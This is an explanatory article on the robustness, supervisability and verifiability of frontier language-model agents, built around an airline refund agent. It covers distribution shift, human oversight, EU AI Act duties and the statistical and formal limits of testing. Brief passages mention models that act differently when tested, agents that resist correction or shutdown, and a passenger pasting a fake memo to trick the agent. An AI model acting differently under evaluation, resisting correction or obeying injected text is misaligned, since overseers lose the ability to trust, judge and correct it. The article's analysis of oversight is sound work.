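# Robustness and supervisability of frontier language models, and the doubts about verifying their reliability

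## What robustness, supervisability and reliability mean

A frontier language model is a general-purpose language model that is among the most capable at the time of its release. Companies often run one as an agent, which means the model works through a task in many steps, choosing the next step as it goes. Software around the model, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, gives it tools, memory and standing instructions. Several distinct properties determine whether people can depend on such an agent, and the phrase "reliable AI" tends to blur them together.

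An airline might put an agent in charge of refunds. A passenger writes that the airline cancelled her connecting flight, that she paid partly with a voucher, and that she wants her money back. The agent looks up the booking, reads the fare rules, works out what the airline owes, calls a payment tool and replies to her. Researchers already test agents on similar work with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes one of them, τ-bench, in which a service agent has to follow company policy while interpreting an underspecified request.

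Capability is whether the agent can do the job at all. If it correctly settles ninety of a hundred sample cases, that average success rate is a good sign of capability. Reliability is a stricter standard, which requires the agent to do the job consistently, predictably and within bounded harm. Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose agent A fails on the same ten cases in every test, all involving vouchers, while agent B fails on a different, random ten each time. The airline can send voucher cases to a clerk and leave the rest to agent A, but it can't do this with agent B because nobody knows which refunds will go wrong.

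The two agents differ in pass^k, the probability that a model succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. Averaged over the hundred cases, agent A's pass^8 is still 0.90. If agent B's attempts succeed independently nine times in ten, its pass^8 is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 0.43. Predictability is measured by calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If refunds that the agent marks as 95% certain turn out correct about 95% of the time, a clerk can focus on the uncertain ones. Reliability also requires a limit on the harm an error can do, because an agent that sometimes pays ten dollars too little can have the same error rate as one that sometimes refunds a whole tour group by mistake. Researchers have broken reliability down much further, in one scheme into twelve metrics.

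Robustness is whether the agent's performance survives a change in conditions, such as a storm that cancels four hundred flights or a new version of the payment tool. Supervisability is how well the airline's staff, or tools acting for them, can observe and judge the agent's work and stop or correct it in time. An agent can have one of these properties without another. For example, it can be very reliable on ordinary days but fail badly in a storm. A mediocre agent whose refunds wait an hour in a queue, where a clerk can cancel them, may serve the airline better than a stronger agent that pays them instantly.

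### Robustness and the distribution of situations

Out-of-distribution robustness is the ability to keep performing on inputs, or under conditions, that differ from those of training and testing. To make this exact, treat each situation the agent may meet as a draw from a probability distribution. Let x stand for a situation (the request, the booking, the state of the airline's systems) and let ℓ(x) stand for the agent's average loss there, counting 0 for a correct refund and 1 for a wrong one. Write P(x) for the probability of meeting x in the tests and Q(x) for the probability of meeting it in deployment. The expected losses are

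L(P) = Σ P(x) ℓ(x)

L(Q) = Σ Q(x) ℓ(x)

where the sums run over every situation x. Testers estimate L(P). The airline and its passengers live with L(Q), and the gap L(Q) − L(P) is the price of the change in conditions. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists this gap among the field's usual metrics, next to plain accuracy on out-of-distribution data, calibration error on the same data, and a separate score for whether a model can tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

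So it makes no sense to call a model robust without qualification. A usable claim includes a set of deployment distributions and a tolerance, and it holds if L(Q) exceeds L(P) by no more than that tolerance for every Q in the set. The size of the gap also depends heavily on what has changed, and four kinds of change have quite different effects.

The mildest change is a new mixture of familiar inputs. In an invented example, 90% of the airline's test cases are simple cancellations, where the agent errs 2% of the time, and 10% are claims after a disrupted flight, where it errs 30% of the time. The overall error rate is 4.8%. If a week of storms shifts the mixture to 40% cancellations and 60% disruption claims, the error rate rises to 18.8%, even though the agent handles each type of case as well as before. The airline can calculate this in advance by reweighting its old test results, if it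 can guess the new mixture and has tested enough disruption claims to trust the 30% figure.

New kinds of input are harder. An executor might ask for a refund on behalf of a passenger who has died, when no test case resembled that request. P(x) is then zero, so reweighting the test results will not help. The airline can only assume that the agent treats the new case roughly as it treats the most similar test cases, and any estimate of its reliability on the new case depends entirely on that assumption.

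Statisticians call both of these changes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer to each input stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), another survey, reports that extensive training data gives language models some resilience to mild covariate shift, but that performance can fall abruptly under severe shift, such as a change to a different language or to highly specialised jargon.

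The tools or the surroundings may also change. The payment tool may begin to time out, or the airline may rewrite its fare rules so that yesterday's correct answer is wrong today. In the formula, the function ℓ itself has changed, so old test results no longer describe the current job. The survey calls a change in the right answers "concept drift" and gives the example of a word that used to signal a negative opinion but has become slang for something good.

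An attacker chooses inputs, so they can't be treated as random draws. For example, a passenger might paste in a paragraph that looks like an internal memo approving full refunds. He is searching for situations where ℓ(x) is large, however rarely they turned up in testing. The relevant measure is therefore the worst loss among all the inputs an attacker can send, rather than the average. A weakness that would surface once in a million ordinary requests can surface daily after somebody posts it on a forum.

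To measure robustness under controlled conditions, researchers often use a perturbation, which is a deliberate change to a task that should not change the right answer, such as a rephrased instruction. The shift from P to Q is then small and known. However carefully researchers choose the test cases, P and Q still differ in that only one of them is a test. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when someone is testing it, may therefore act differently in the two settings even on identical requests.

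### Out of distribution relative to what?

The definition refers to training as well as testing, which makes it hard to apply to frontier models. Developers train these models on vast quantities of text and mostly do not disclose what is in it, so an outsider who writes an odd request cannot show that nothing like it was in the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that true out-of-distribution datasets are hard to define for massively pre-trained models, and it starts with a toy setting instead. The researchers trained a model only on TinyStories, a corpus of short stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a misspelling could not change how the text was split into units. They then put a single typo into each of a chosen percentage of the words. Because the model had essentially never seen a typo, the misspelled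 stories were out of distribution by construction, and raising the percentage moved them further out.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) applies the same strategy to reasoning. A chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes while working towards an answer or action. The researchers trained models from scratch in their own environment, DataAlchemy, so that no test item could have leaked into training. They then separately varied the task, the length of the reasoning and the format of the prompt.

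This control is practical only with small models, and a model trained only on children's stories or synthetic puzzles is useful for studying how generalisation fails but much less useful for estimating how often a frontier model will fail on refunds. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, stays closer to real systems. It collects pictures with unusual content, such as objects that are not the main subject of the image, and estimates how much they overlap in meaning with the training collections of open models. It concludes, at 95% confidence, that at least 90% of open-source models have an overlap of no more than 5%. It then assumes that this result extends to closed models, which is plausible because developers probably draw on similar public sources, but outsiders cannot check it.

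An airline can avoid much of this because it knows its own test cases and can log its live traffic. It can therefore compare P with Q without seeing the training data, at least on the features it records. The training data still matter if they included the test questions, because the measured L(P) will then be too low to be an accurate baseline.

### Supervisability and its neighbours

A model is supervisable, in the ordinary sense of the word, if people can observe its work, judge whether it is acceptable, and stop or correct it in time. The term has no settled technical definition.

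Observing the refund agent means having something like a log of every booking it opened and every payment it made. Judging its work takes more, because a busy clerk can't judge the work from a log of four thousand lines, and a clerk who sees only the agent's own summary of the fare rules has no independent way to check the agent's decisions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* therefore says that oversight of a running agent needs an independent basis for judgement, a limit on the agent's authority, a checkpoint that depends on the risk of the step, and a working way to stop the agent. It also ties the need for confirmation to the kind of step. Looking up a booking may need no interruption, but a step that changes something in the world, like sending money, may need approval first.

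Timing is the condition designers most easily overlook. A clerk who reviews refunds every Friday can see and judge every one, but only after the money has gone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency measures such as kill switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take consequential and irreversible actions, and that agents working at superhuman speed and scale are hard to oversee in practice. It also raises the objection that effective oversight costs money and can undermine the reason for buying an autonomous agent. Supervising every refund fully would mean employing the clerks again, so it is usually more useful to ask which actions need a checkpoint.

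Supervisability is a term of art in work on military systems. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions that testers make about the systems they test. They grouped these into four clusters, one of which is supervisability. On their account, a supervisor needs a usable mental picture of what the system is doing, what it will probably do next and where its competence ends. The supervisor also needs situation awareness, the authority to intervene, enough time to act before harm occurs, and a manageable number of systems to watch. Because they treat supervisability as a property of the operator and the system together, they identify it but do not assess it. Assessing it would require experiments on people, with a stable system as a baseline.

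Supervisability depends on how a model is overseen as well as on the model itself, so a developer cannot measure it for the model alone and list it on a data sheet. The same refund agent may be supervisable when each clerk oversees two agents but not when each clerk oversees forty.

Several related terms overlap with supervisability. Monitorability is how well a monitor, human or automatic, can tell a model's good behaviour from bad using what it can see. Researchers have begun to measure it, mostly for chains of thought, and *Monitoring Monitorability* proposes a metric. Correctability is whether people can stop, change or undo a model's course of action. Controllability is close to correctability but has more of an engineering emphasis, and usually refers to whether operators can steer and stop a system. Corrigibility, a term from AI alignment research, is a system's disposition not to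 resist or evade its operators when they try to correct it or shut it down. An agent can be correctable without being corrigible if its operators can overcome its resistance, for example because they alone control access to the payment system.

Human oversight is something people do, and supervisability is the property that makes it possible to do well. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) sets out to separate oversight from control, which many writers conflate. It argues that both when people step in and the layer at which they act matter: governance, the working arrangements between people and machines, or engineering.

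### What overseers need

In the summer of 2025, experts in computing, psychology, philosophy and law worked on a definition of human oversight at a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports their definition of oversight as "a human activity to monitor and intervene in AI-supported tasks", typically while the system is running, with the aim of reducing risks sufficiently. Whether oversight works depends on the overseer meeting four conditions.

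- Epistemic access: she can find out what she needs to know about the system and the situation. The clerk can see the fare rules and the passenger's original message.
- Causal power: what she does changes the outcome. Her "reject" button blocks the payment.
- Self-control: she can act on her own judgement, which roughly means in spite of fatigue, haste or habit. She still reads the three-hundredth refund of the day.
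- Fitting intentions: she is trying to reduce the risk. She is not trying to clear the queue before lunch.

Access and power depend mostly on how the airline designs and sets up the system. Self-control and intentions belong to the clerk, although the airline influences both through workload and bonuses. Supervisability therefore covers access and power but not the clerk's self-control and intentions. An airline can build a perfectly supervisable agent and still get no oversight if the clerk approves everything.

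At the same seminar, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz argued that an overseer is effective exactly when she is morally responsible for the outcome and has fitting intentions. If they are right, blaming a clerk who lacked the information or the power to stop a bad refund is unkind and also mistaken about her responsibility. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which develops the seminar's ideas into a framework, similarly argues that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control by giving people the responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it.

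Their framework judges how effective oversight is by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and it distinguishes three levels of ambition. In a handover, people take over the work when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, they spot bad outputs and override them. In synergy, the most demanding level, the overseer intervenes only on bad outputs, and at best person and machine together do better than either would alone. The distinction matters for claims that "a human reviews every decision", because a reviewer who wrongly rejects good refunds as often as she catches bad ones detects some errors but adds as many of her own.

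Besides real-time oversight of single outputs, Gaube and colleagues also describe a systemic layer, where developers watch aggregate behaviour and retrain or redesign the system, and a compliance layer, where officers enforce rules and contracts. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a similarly wide notion of oversight that includes audits before deployment, monitoring during use and the investigation of incidents afterwards. On this view, the airline's weekly review is still useful oversight even though it comes too late to save any single refund, because it can reveal that the agent misreads vouchers.

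### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes both ideas legal duties for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to interpret that output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement.

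Most of that list covers epistemic access and causal power in legal terms. The clause on automation bias comes closest to self-control, and nothing in the list deals with intentions. However, as Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained at Dagstuhl, another article obliges the organisation using the system to pick overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The "safe state" can also be hard to define. A car can reach one by pulling over, but a Dagstuhl working group that looked at hiring software found it an open problem to say what a safe state would be for a system that does not work in real time. A refund agent that halts after paying the passenger but before updating the booking has not reached one.

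Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of each and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, and resilient to outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The article contains no numbers, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's mark-up of the amended Act. Instead, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand. In the notation above, a provider must choose a limit for L(P) before testing, and Article 13 requires it to tell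 users about foreseeable circumstances that could make L(Q) worse.

The duties apply to systems in particular uses. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by another law firm, Cuatrecasas, describes two groups. The first is stand-alone systems in fields that Annex III of the Act lists, among them biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The second, covered by Annex I, is AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. An airline's refund agent does not obviously fall into either group, so probably neither article would bind it. General-purpose models have their own rules. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) traces how the demands of Article 15 differ from those of Article 55, which concerns those models, and finds legal problems and shortcomings in both.

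The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed Articles 14 and 15, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to the Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to the Annex I products. The general date had been 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. As of October 2026, neither article binds anyone. The duties on makers of general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, and enforcement started a year later, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. One reason the regulation gives for delaying the high-risk rules is the late preparation of technical standards, which would have shown providers what "appropriate" accuracy and robustness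 look like in practice.

### Verification, validation and the claim itself

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, and a standard of that sort would have to address both. Verification, in the narrow sense, checks a system against its specification, for example whether the agent ever refunds more than the passenger paid. Validation checks whether a system that meets its specification does what people need. An agent might obey every written fare rule and still enrage passengers because the rules don't cover a volcanic ash cloud. The AI Act lists both among the procedures that a provider's quality management must include. Verification in the narrow sense is often hard to apply to language models, since nobody has written a full specification of a good reply to an upset customer. Researchers therefore tend to use "verification" more broadly, to mean producing evidence strong enough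 to justify a stated claim about a system's behaviour. The doubts about whether anyone can verify reliability concern this broad sense.

Such evidence is often presented in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Richard and colleagues describe the related assurance case as having three parts: claims about what must hold, evidence from testing, and an argument for why results under test conditions should hold for the system in service. For agents, they see the problem in the argument. An agent that accumulates memory changes from week to week, even if nobody has announced a change, and it may gain tools or data sources it lacked during testing. Even if the tests were impeccable, the argument that their results apply to the airline's help desk lacks support.

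They find no support in the record for sweeping claims about how a whole system will behave, but they think that claims for a bounded role, with measured variation between runs and hard limits on what the agent may do, can be supported as the methods mature. "The refund agent is reliable" is a sweeping claim. A narrow claim would be that, for requests in English about single tickets and with the payment tool as configured in September, the agent pays out money the airline does not owe in fewer than one case in a thousand, with 95% confidence. The airline could check whether that claim is true. So for any evidence about these models, whether a proof, a benchmark score or a log of real use, the question is what claim about reliability it is being used to support, for which conditions, and with what confidence.

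## What tests and proofs can establish in principle

The narrow claim about the refund agent was that, with 95% confidence, it pays out money the airline does not owe in fewer than one case in a thousand. The most direct way to support this is to give the agent a long series of requests, check every result and count the mistakes, ideally finding none.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose the trials are independent and the agent fails each one with the same unknown probability p. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. If p were 5%, a clean run of 100 trials would happen only about 0.6% of the time, so a tester who sees one can reasonably conclude that p is lower. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen exactly 5% of the time:

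(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this limit is very close to 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p and ln 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 300 clean trials, the exact formula gives 0.99% and the rule gives 1%.

The 95% is a property of the method. If testers apply it to many agents whose true failure rates are above the limit, fewer than 5% of them will pass by luck. This does not mean that this particular agent has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below the limit, since that also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

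Solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up, as the smallest number of trials that can support a claim if none fails. The last column assumes the airline can run and check 1,000 trials a day.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 100 | 299 | 7 hours |
| below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 days |
| below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30 days |
| below 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 300 days |
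| below 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 8,200 years |

So the airline needs 2,995 trials without a failure, and more if the agent fails even once. One failure among 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. *RubricWorld* (2026), a method for improving the rubrics that AI graders use, applies the same arithmetic as a safeguard. It marks a claim as unsupported if the sample is too small to establish it even with a perfect result.

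Repeated runs of the same case may not be independent. If the airline runs ten voucher cases thirty times each, it may have 300 runs without a failure. But if failures depend on the case, as they did for agent A, it has only ten independent samples, and the limit is 26%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found similar problems in the zero or near-zero results that AI developers publish. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted challenge tasks, with thirty attempts at each, while Google's Gemini report allowed between five and thirty attempts depending on the task's complexity. A 0% reported without the number of trials is even less informative, because it could mean no failures in 50 trials, which gives a limit of about 6%, or four failures in 1,000, rounded down.

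Within these conditions, a clean result, meaning one with no failures, can be good evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how far such a result should shift the odds between two hypotheses, one with twice the failure rate of the other. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 138 clean prompts halve the odds on the worse hypothesis and 458 cut them tenfold. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, 520 clean prompts, the size of the safety benchmark AdvBench, only multiply the odds on the worse hypothesis by 0.77. Even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds for failures rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur argues, the field should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

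A more discriminating test can provide stronger evidence. If an expert attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed attack shifts the odds ninefold toward the model being safe. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to shift the odds as much at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. However, this calculation requires knowing both of the attack's success rates, and Kaur's figures are only illustrations. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence when it fails.

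### The case against testing for very high reliability

Civil aviation requires far more than one in a thousand. The requirement engineers quote most often is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, a failure-free test to demonstrate this would have to last about three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on a single computer running continuously. The target is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

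Two papers from 1993 made the classic argument that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability that life-critical software needs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which means it runs for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Testing one copy until it fails would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

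Butler and Finelli also examined a cleverer approach, in which testers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Assuming that this trend would continue, they calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testers find the bugs that cause the most failures early, so each further gain in reliability takes more testing than the previous one.

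Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument that assumes an observer with no prior opinion about the software. For this observer, after t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the software has an even chance of running as long again as it already has. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of observation. (The rule of three gives three billion because it demands 95% confidence.) Strong prior beliefs could shorten the wait, but the conclusion would then depend almost entirely on them. An observer who concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must essentially have believed that at the start.

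Self-driving cars revived the argument. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier than human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that they are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test detects the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, so the test for them is a manageable 3.9 million miles without an injury. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a thread on an engineers' mailing list, Ladkin was disappointed that the paper cites neither of its 1993 predecessors.

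Large fleets have made those distances less hypothetical. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers in the same areas. These are the company's own figures, but they show that rare harms become measurable once a system operates on a large enough scale. However, most of that evidence came when the cars were already carrying passengers.

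How much of this applies to language models depends on the claim. Few uses need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly, which describes many language tasks. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, even their extreme target needs only 16 days of testing. For example, an airline can simulate refund requests in parallel far faster than passengers send them.

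Somebody still has to decide whether each answer is right. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and observed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so the remaining doubts concerned the test software and the "oracle", the procedure that judges the answers. If a grader catches a random half of the agent's mistakes, a clean record of n trials supports an upper limit of 6/n on the error rate instead of 3/n. If the grader misreads the voucher rules in the same way as the agent, no number of trials will reveal the error.

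*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) shows how precisely testers can now measure reliability on narrow tasks. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. The researchers generated questions from templates and let each model answer by majority vote. With eight votes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had no failures on five templates within a budget of 100,000 runs, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had none on four. Even if every run was an independent trial, 100,000 runs without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of only three in 100,000, which is three times the five-nines rate.

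Engineers had hoped to build very reliable software by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. This depended on the versions failing independently. Littlewood and Strigini explained that they don't, because some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* finds a similar pattern within single models, where adding votes concentrates the remaining failures on particular kinds of input. Majority voting among three attempts would cut agent B's random 10% error rate to 2.8%, but it wouldn't help agent A, which gets the same ten cases wrong every time.

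Littlewood and Strigini drew the partly practical conclusion that designers can arrange a system's surroundings so that nobody needs ultra-reliable software. British nuclear guidance did this when it told assessors never to credit safety-critical software with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000. A test of 30,000 trials without a failure can support that figure. Littlewood and Strigini later complained that readers had treated such numbers as a universal limit, when the real limit depends on the system and how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

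### When use differs from the test

The rule of three says nothing about situations that the test could not have included. Suppose 300 clean trials give a 1% limit, but 2% of real requests are of a kind the testers never sampled, such as refunds for passengers who have died. In the worst case the agent fails on all of these. The overall limit is then

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100% = 2.98%

or about 3%. More testing of the familiar kinds hardly helps. A million clean trials would shrink the first term almost to nothing and leave a total just above 2%. To support the claim of one failure in a thousand, the airline would have to show that the unsampled kinds make up less than a thousandth of its traffic, or else test them.

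An operator can use its own logs to estimate the share of real requests that are of kinds its test did not cover. If 368 real requests, chosen at random, are all of kinds the test covered, that share is below 1% with 97.5% confidence. Another 368 trials on the covered kinds without a failure put the failure rate there below 1% with the same confidence. Each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence, and the overall failure rate is then at most about 2%. This works only if a reviewer can recognise a new kind of request. A request that looks ordinary to the reviewer but confuses the model will be counted as covered.

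Kaur lists the same requirement as one of three that any test must meet: enough trials, test inputs that represent real use, and success that carries over to inputs beyond the test set. A larger sample satisfies only the first, and representing real use is especially hard when attackers choose their own inputs.

### New versions and old evidence

Every figure so far describes one fixed system. When a developer retrains the model, or the airline rewrites its instructions or connects a new payment tool, p may change, and strictly the count of clean trials returns to zero. Koopman, a safety engineer, likewise objected in the thread where Ladkin wrote that every update to a driverless car's software, perhaps weekly, and every change in its surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. Waymo's 220 million miles are evidence about the current software only if the many versions that drove them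 behave alike.

Model updates also limit how much reliability can be shown in operation. If the agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and the model changes every month, no version completes more than about 30,000 refunds. Even if none of them fails, that record cannot support a claimed failure rate below one in 10,000.

Evidence about an old version of a program is still useful after an update, since the new version usually resembles the old one. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence this resemblance justifies. If a development method has produced n successful products out of n, and the observer started with no opinion, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is about 92%, which is encouraging but too low to support a claim that the chance of failure is one in a thousand. A stronger conclusion needs a measure of how similar two pieces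 of software are, and they knew of none. A fix can also introduce new faults, with no upper bound on the harm they can do, and the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards.

Conventional engineers can sometimes get around this by making small, well-understood changes to one part at a time. Retraining a language model may alter behaviour unrelated to the fault that prompted it, and nobody can tell from the changed weights which behaviour is affected. Changing the harness is easier to reason about, because an engineer can see that a new seat-map tool does not touch the payment code, but the new tool still alters the text that the model reads at each step. A regression test, which reruns the old cases on the new version, shows whether familiar failures have returned but, like the original test, cannot detect failures outside those cases.

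### What Rice's theorem rules out

A proof might cover every situation even if testing cannot. People sometimes object that such a proof is mathematically impossible, citing a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem is about properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

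Suppose there were a perfect checker for the property "never refunds more than the fare". For any program M and any input, we can write a new program that first runs M on that input and, if M finishes, refunds double the fare. The new program breaks the rule exactly when M finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program finishes on any input. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve, so the checker cannot exist.

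The theorem rules out a universal checker, but it still allows proofs about particular programs, which programmers produce routinely. It also allows a checker that is always right when it gives a verdict but sometimes returns "unknown."

Any exactly defined question about the behaviour of a language model with fixed weights and bounded inputs is decidable. The model has a finite vocabulary of tokens (the pieces of words it reads) and a maximum input length, so the number of possible inputs is finite. A computer could in principle try every one and calculate the model's output probabilities for each. In practice, there are far too many to try. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

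An agent that can write and run its own code, with unlimited time and external memory, is closer to the arbitrary programs that Rice's theorem covers. But limiting its steps and storage makes the system finite again. So the theorem is a poor argument that language models can't be verified. The better arguments are about how much computation verification takes and what should be proved.

### What formal verification can prove about networks

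To formally verify a neural network, researchers precisely define a set of inputs and a property of the output, then try to prove that the property holds for every input in the set without testing each one.

A common verification method calculates the range of values each unit in the network can output. If a unit calculates 2a − b, where a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0 and 0.2, its output must lie between 1.6 and 2.2. The verifier repeats this layer by layer, and if the final ranges exclude every wrong output, it has a proof. But the calculated ranges tend to be wider than the true ones. If a unit calculates x − x, with x between 0 and 1, the method gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. After many layers the ranges can become too wide to prove anything.

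The alternative is to examine cases exactly. In the most common type of network, each hidden unit is either on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations. Good solvers eliminate most of them, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

Researchers have nonetheless proved useful properties of some neural networks. The standard example is ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden units, that take in the positions and speeds of two aircraft and score a handful of possible manoeuvres. Verifiers have proved, for example, that in some of these networks the score for one manoeuvre never crosses a set threshold when the other aircraft is distant and slow. For some image classifiers with millions of parameters, verifiers can now prove that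 no sufficiently small change to the pixels of a given picture will alter its label. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. They also feed each token they produce back in as input, so a proof about a whole reply would have to cover a long chain of computations.

Faster computers might narrow that gap, but they would not supply the missing specification. Distances and speeds are enough to define the collision-avoidance property, whereas nobody has a formula for a correct reply to a passenger whose mother has just died. Even the modest property behind the image proofs is hard to apply to text. A picture with slightly altered pixels still shows the same thing, but a single word can change the meaning of a sentence. "I cancelled the flight" and "I never cancelled the flight" call for different refunds. To prove that an agent gives the same answer to every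 rephrasing, someone must first define the set of rephrasings exactly.

Littlewood and Strigini described the general form of this problem in 1993. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, which may not match the world, and the proof itself can contain mistakes. For example, the derivation of one theorem in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026), a theoretical paper on testing, ends with a note that the sample size in the theorem's statement is insufficient, and replaces it with one more than nine times as large. Machine checking can catch such errors, but it cannot catch a mismatch between the description and the world.

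Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only for systems designed to allow it, with few interacting parts. With language models, developers design the architecture, but training produces the behaviour, and no theory yet predicts that behaviour well. Beisbart (2026) notes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that computer scientists still struggle to explain why some models do so well on new data.

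### Proofs around the model and answers a machine can check

One response to these doubts is to prove a narrower claim. The airline can write a payment tool that refuses any refund larger than the fare on record, and prove that the code does this. The agent then cannot overpay a booking whatever the model does, even if the model changes or someone tricks it. This is an old principle in safety engineering. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions in separate, simple subsystems because people can then analyse them separately.

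The guarantee assumes that every payment goes through the tool, that the fare on record is right, and that the property covers the harm people care about. For example, a refund within the fare can still go to the wrong passenger. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they thought no problem qualified at the time. By 2011 they judged that the tools had improved but complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, which people who rely on proofs need to know.

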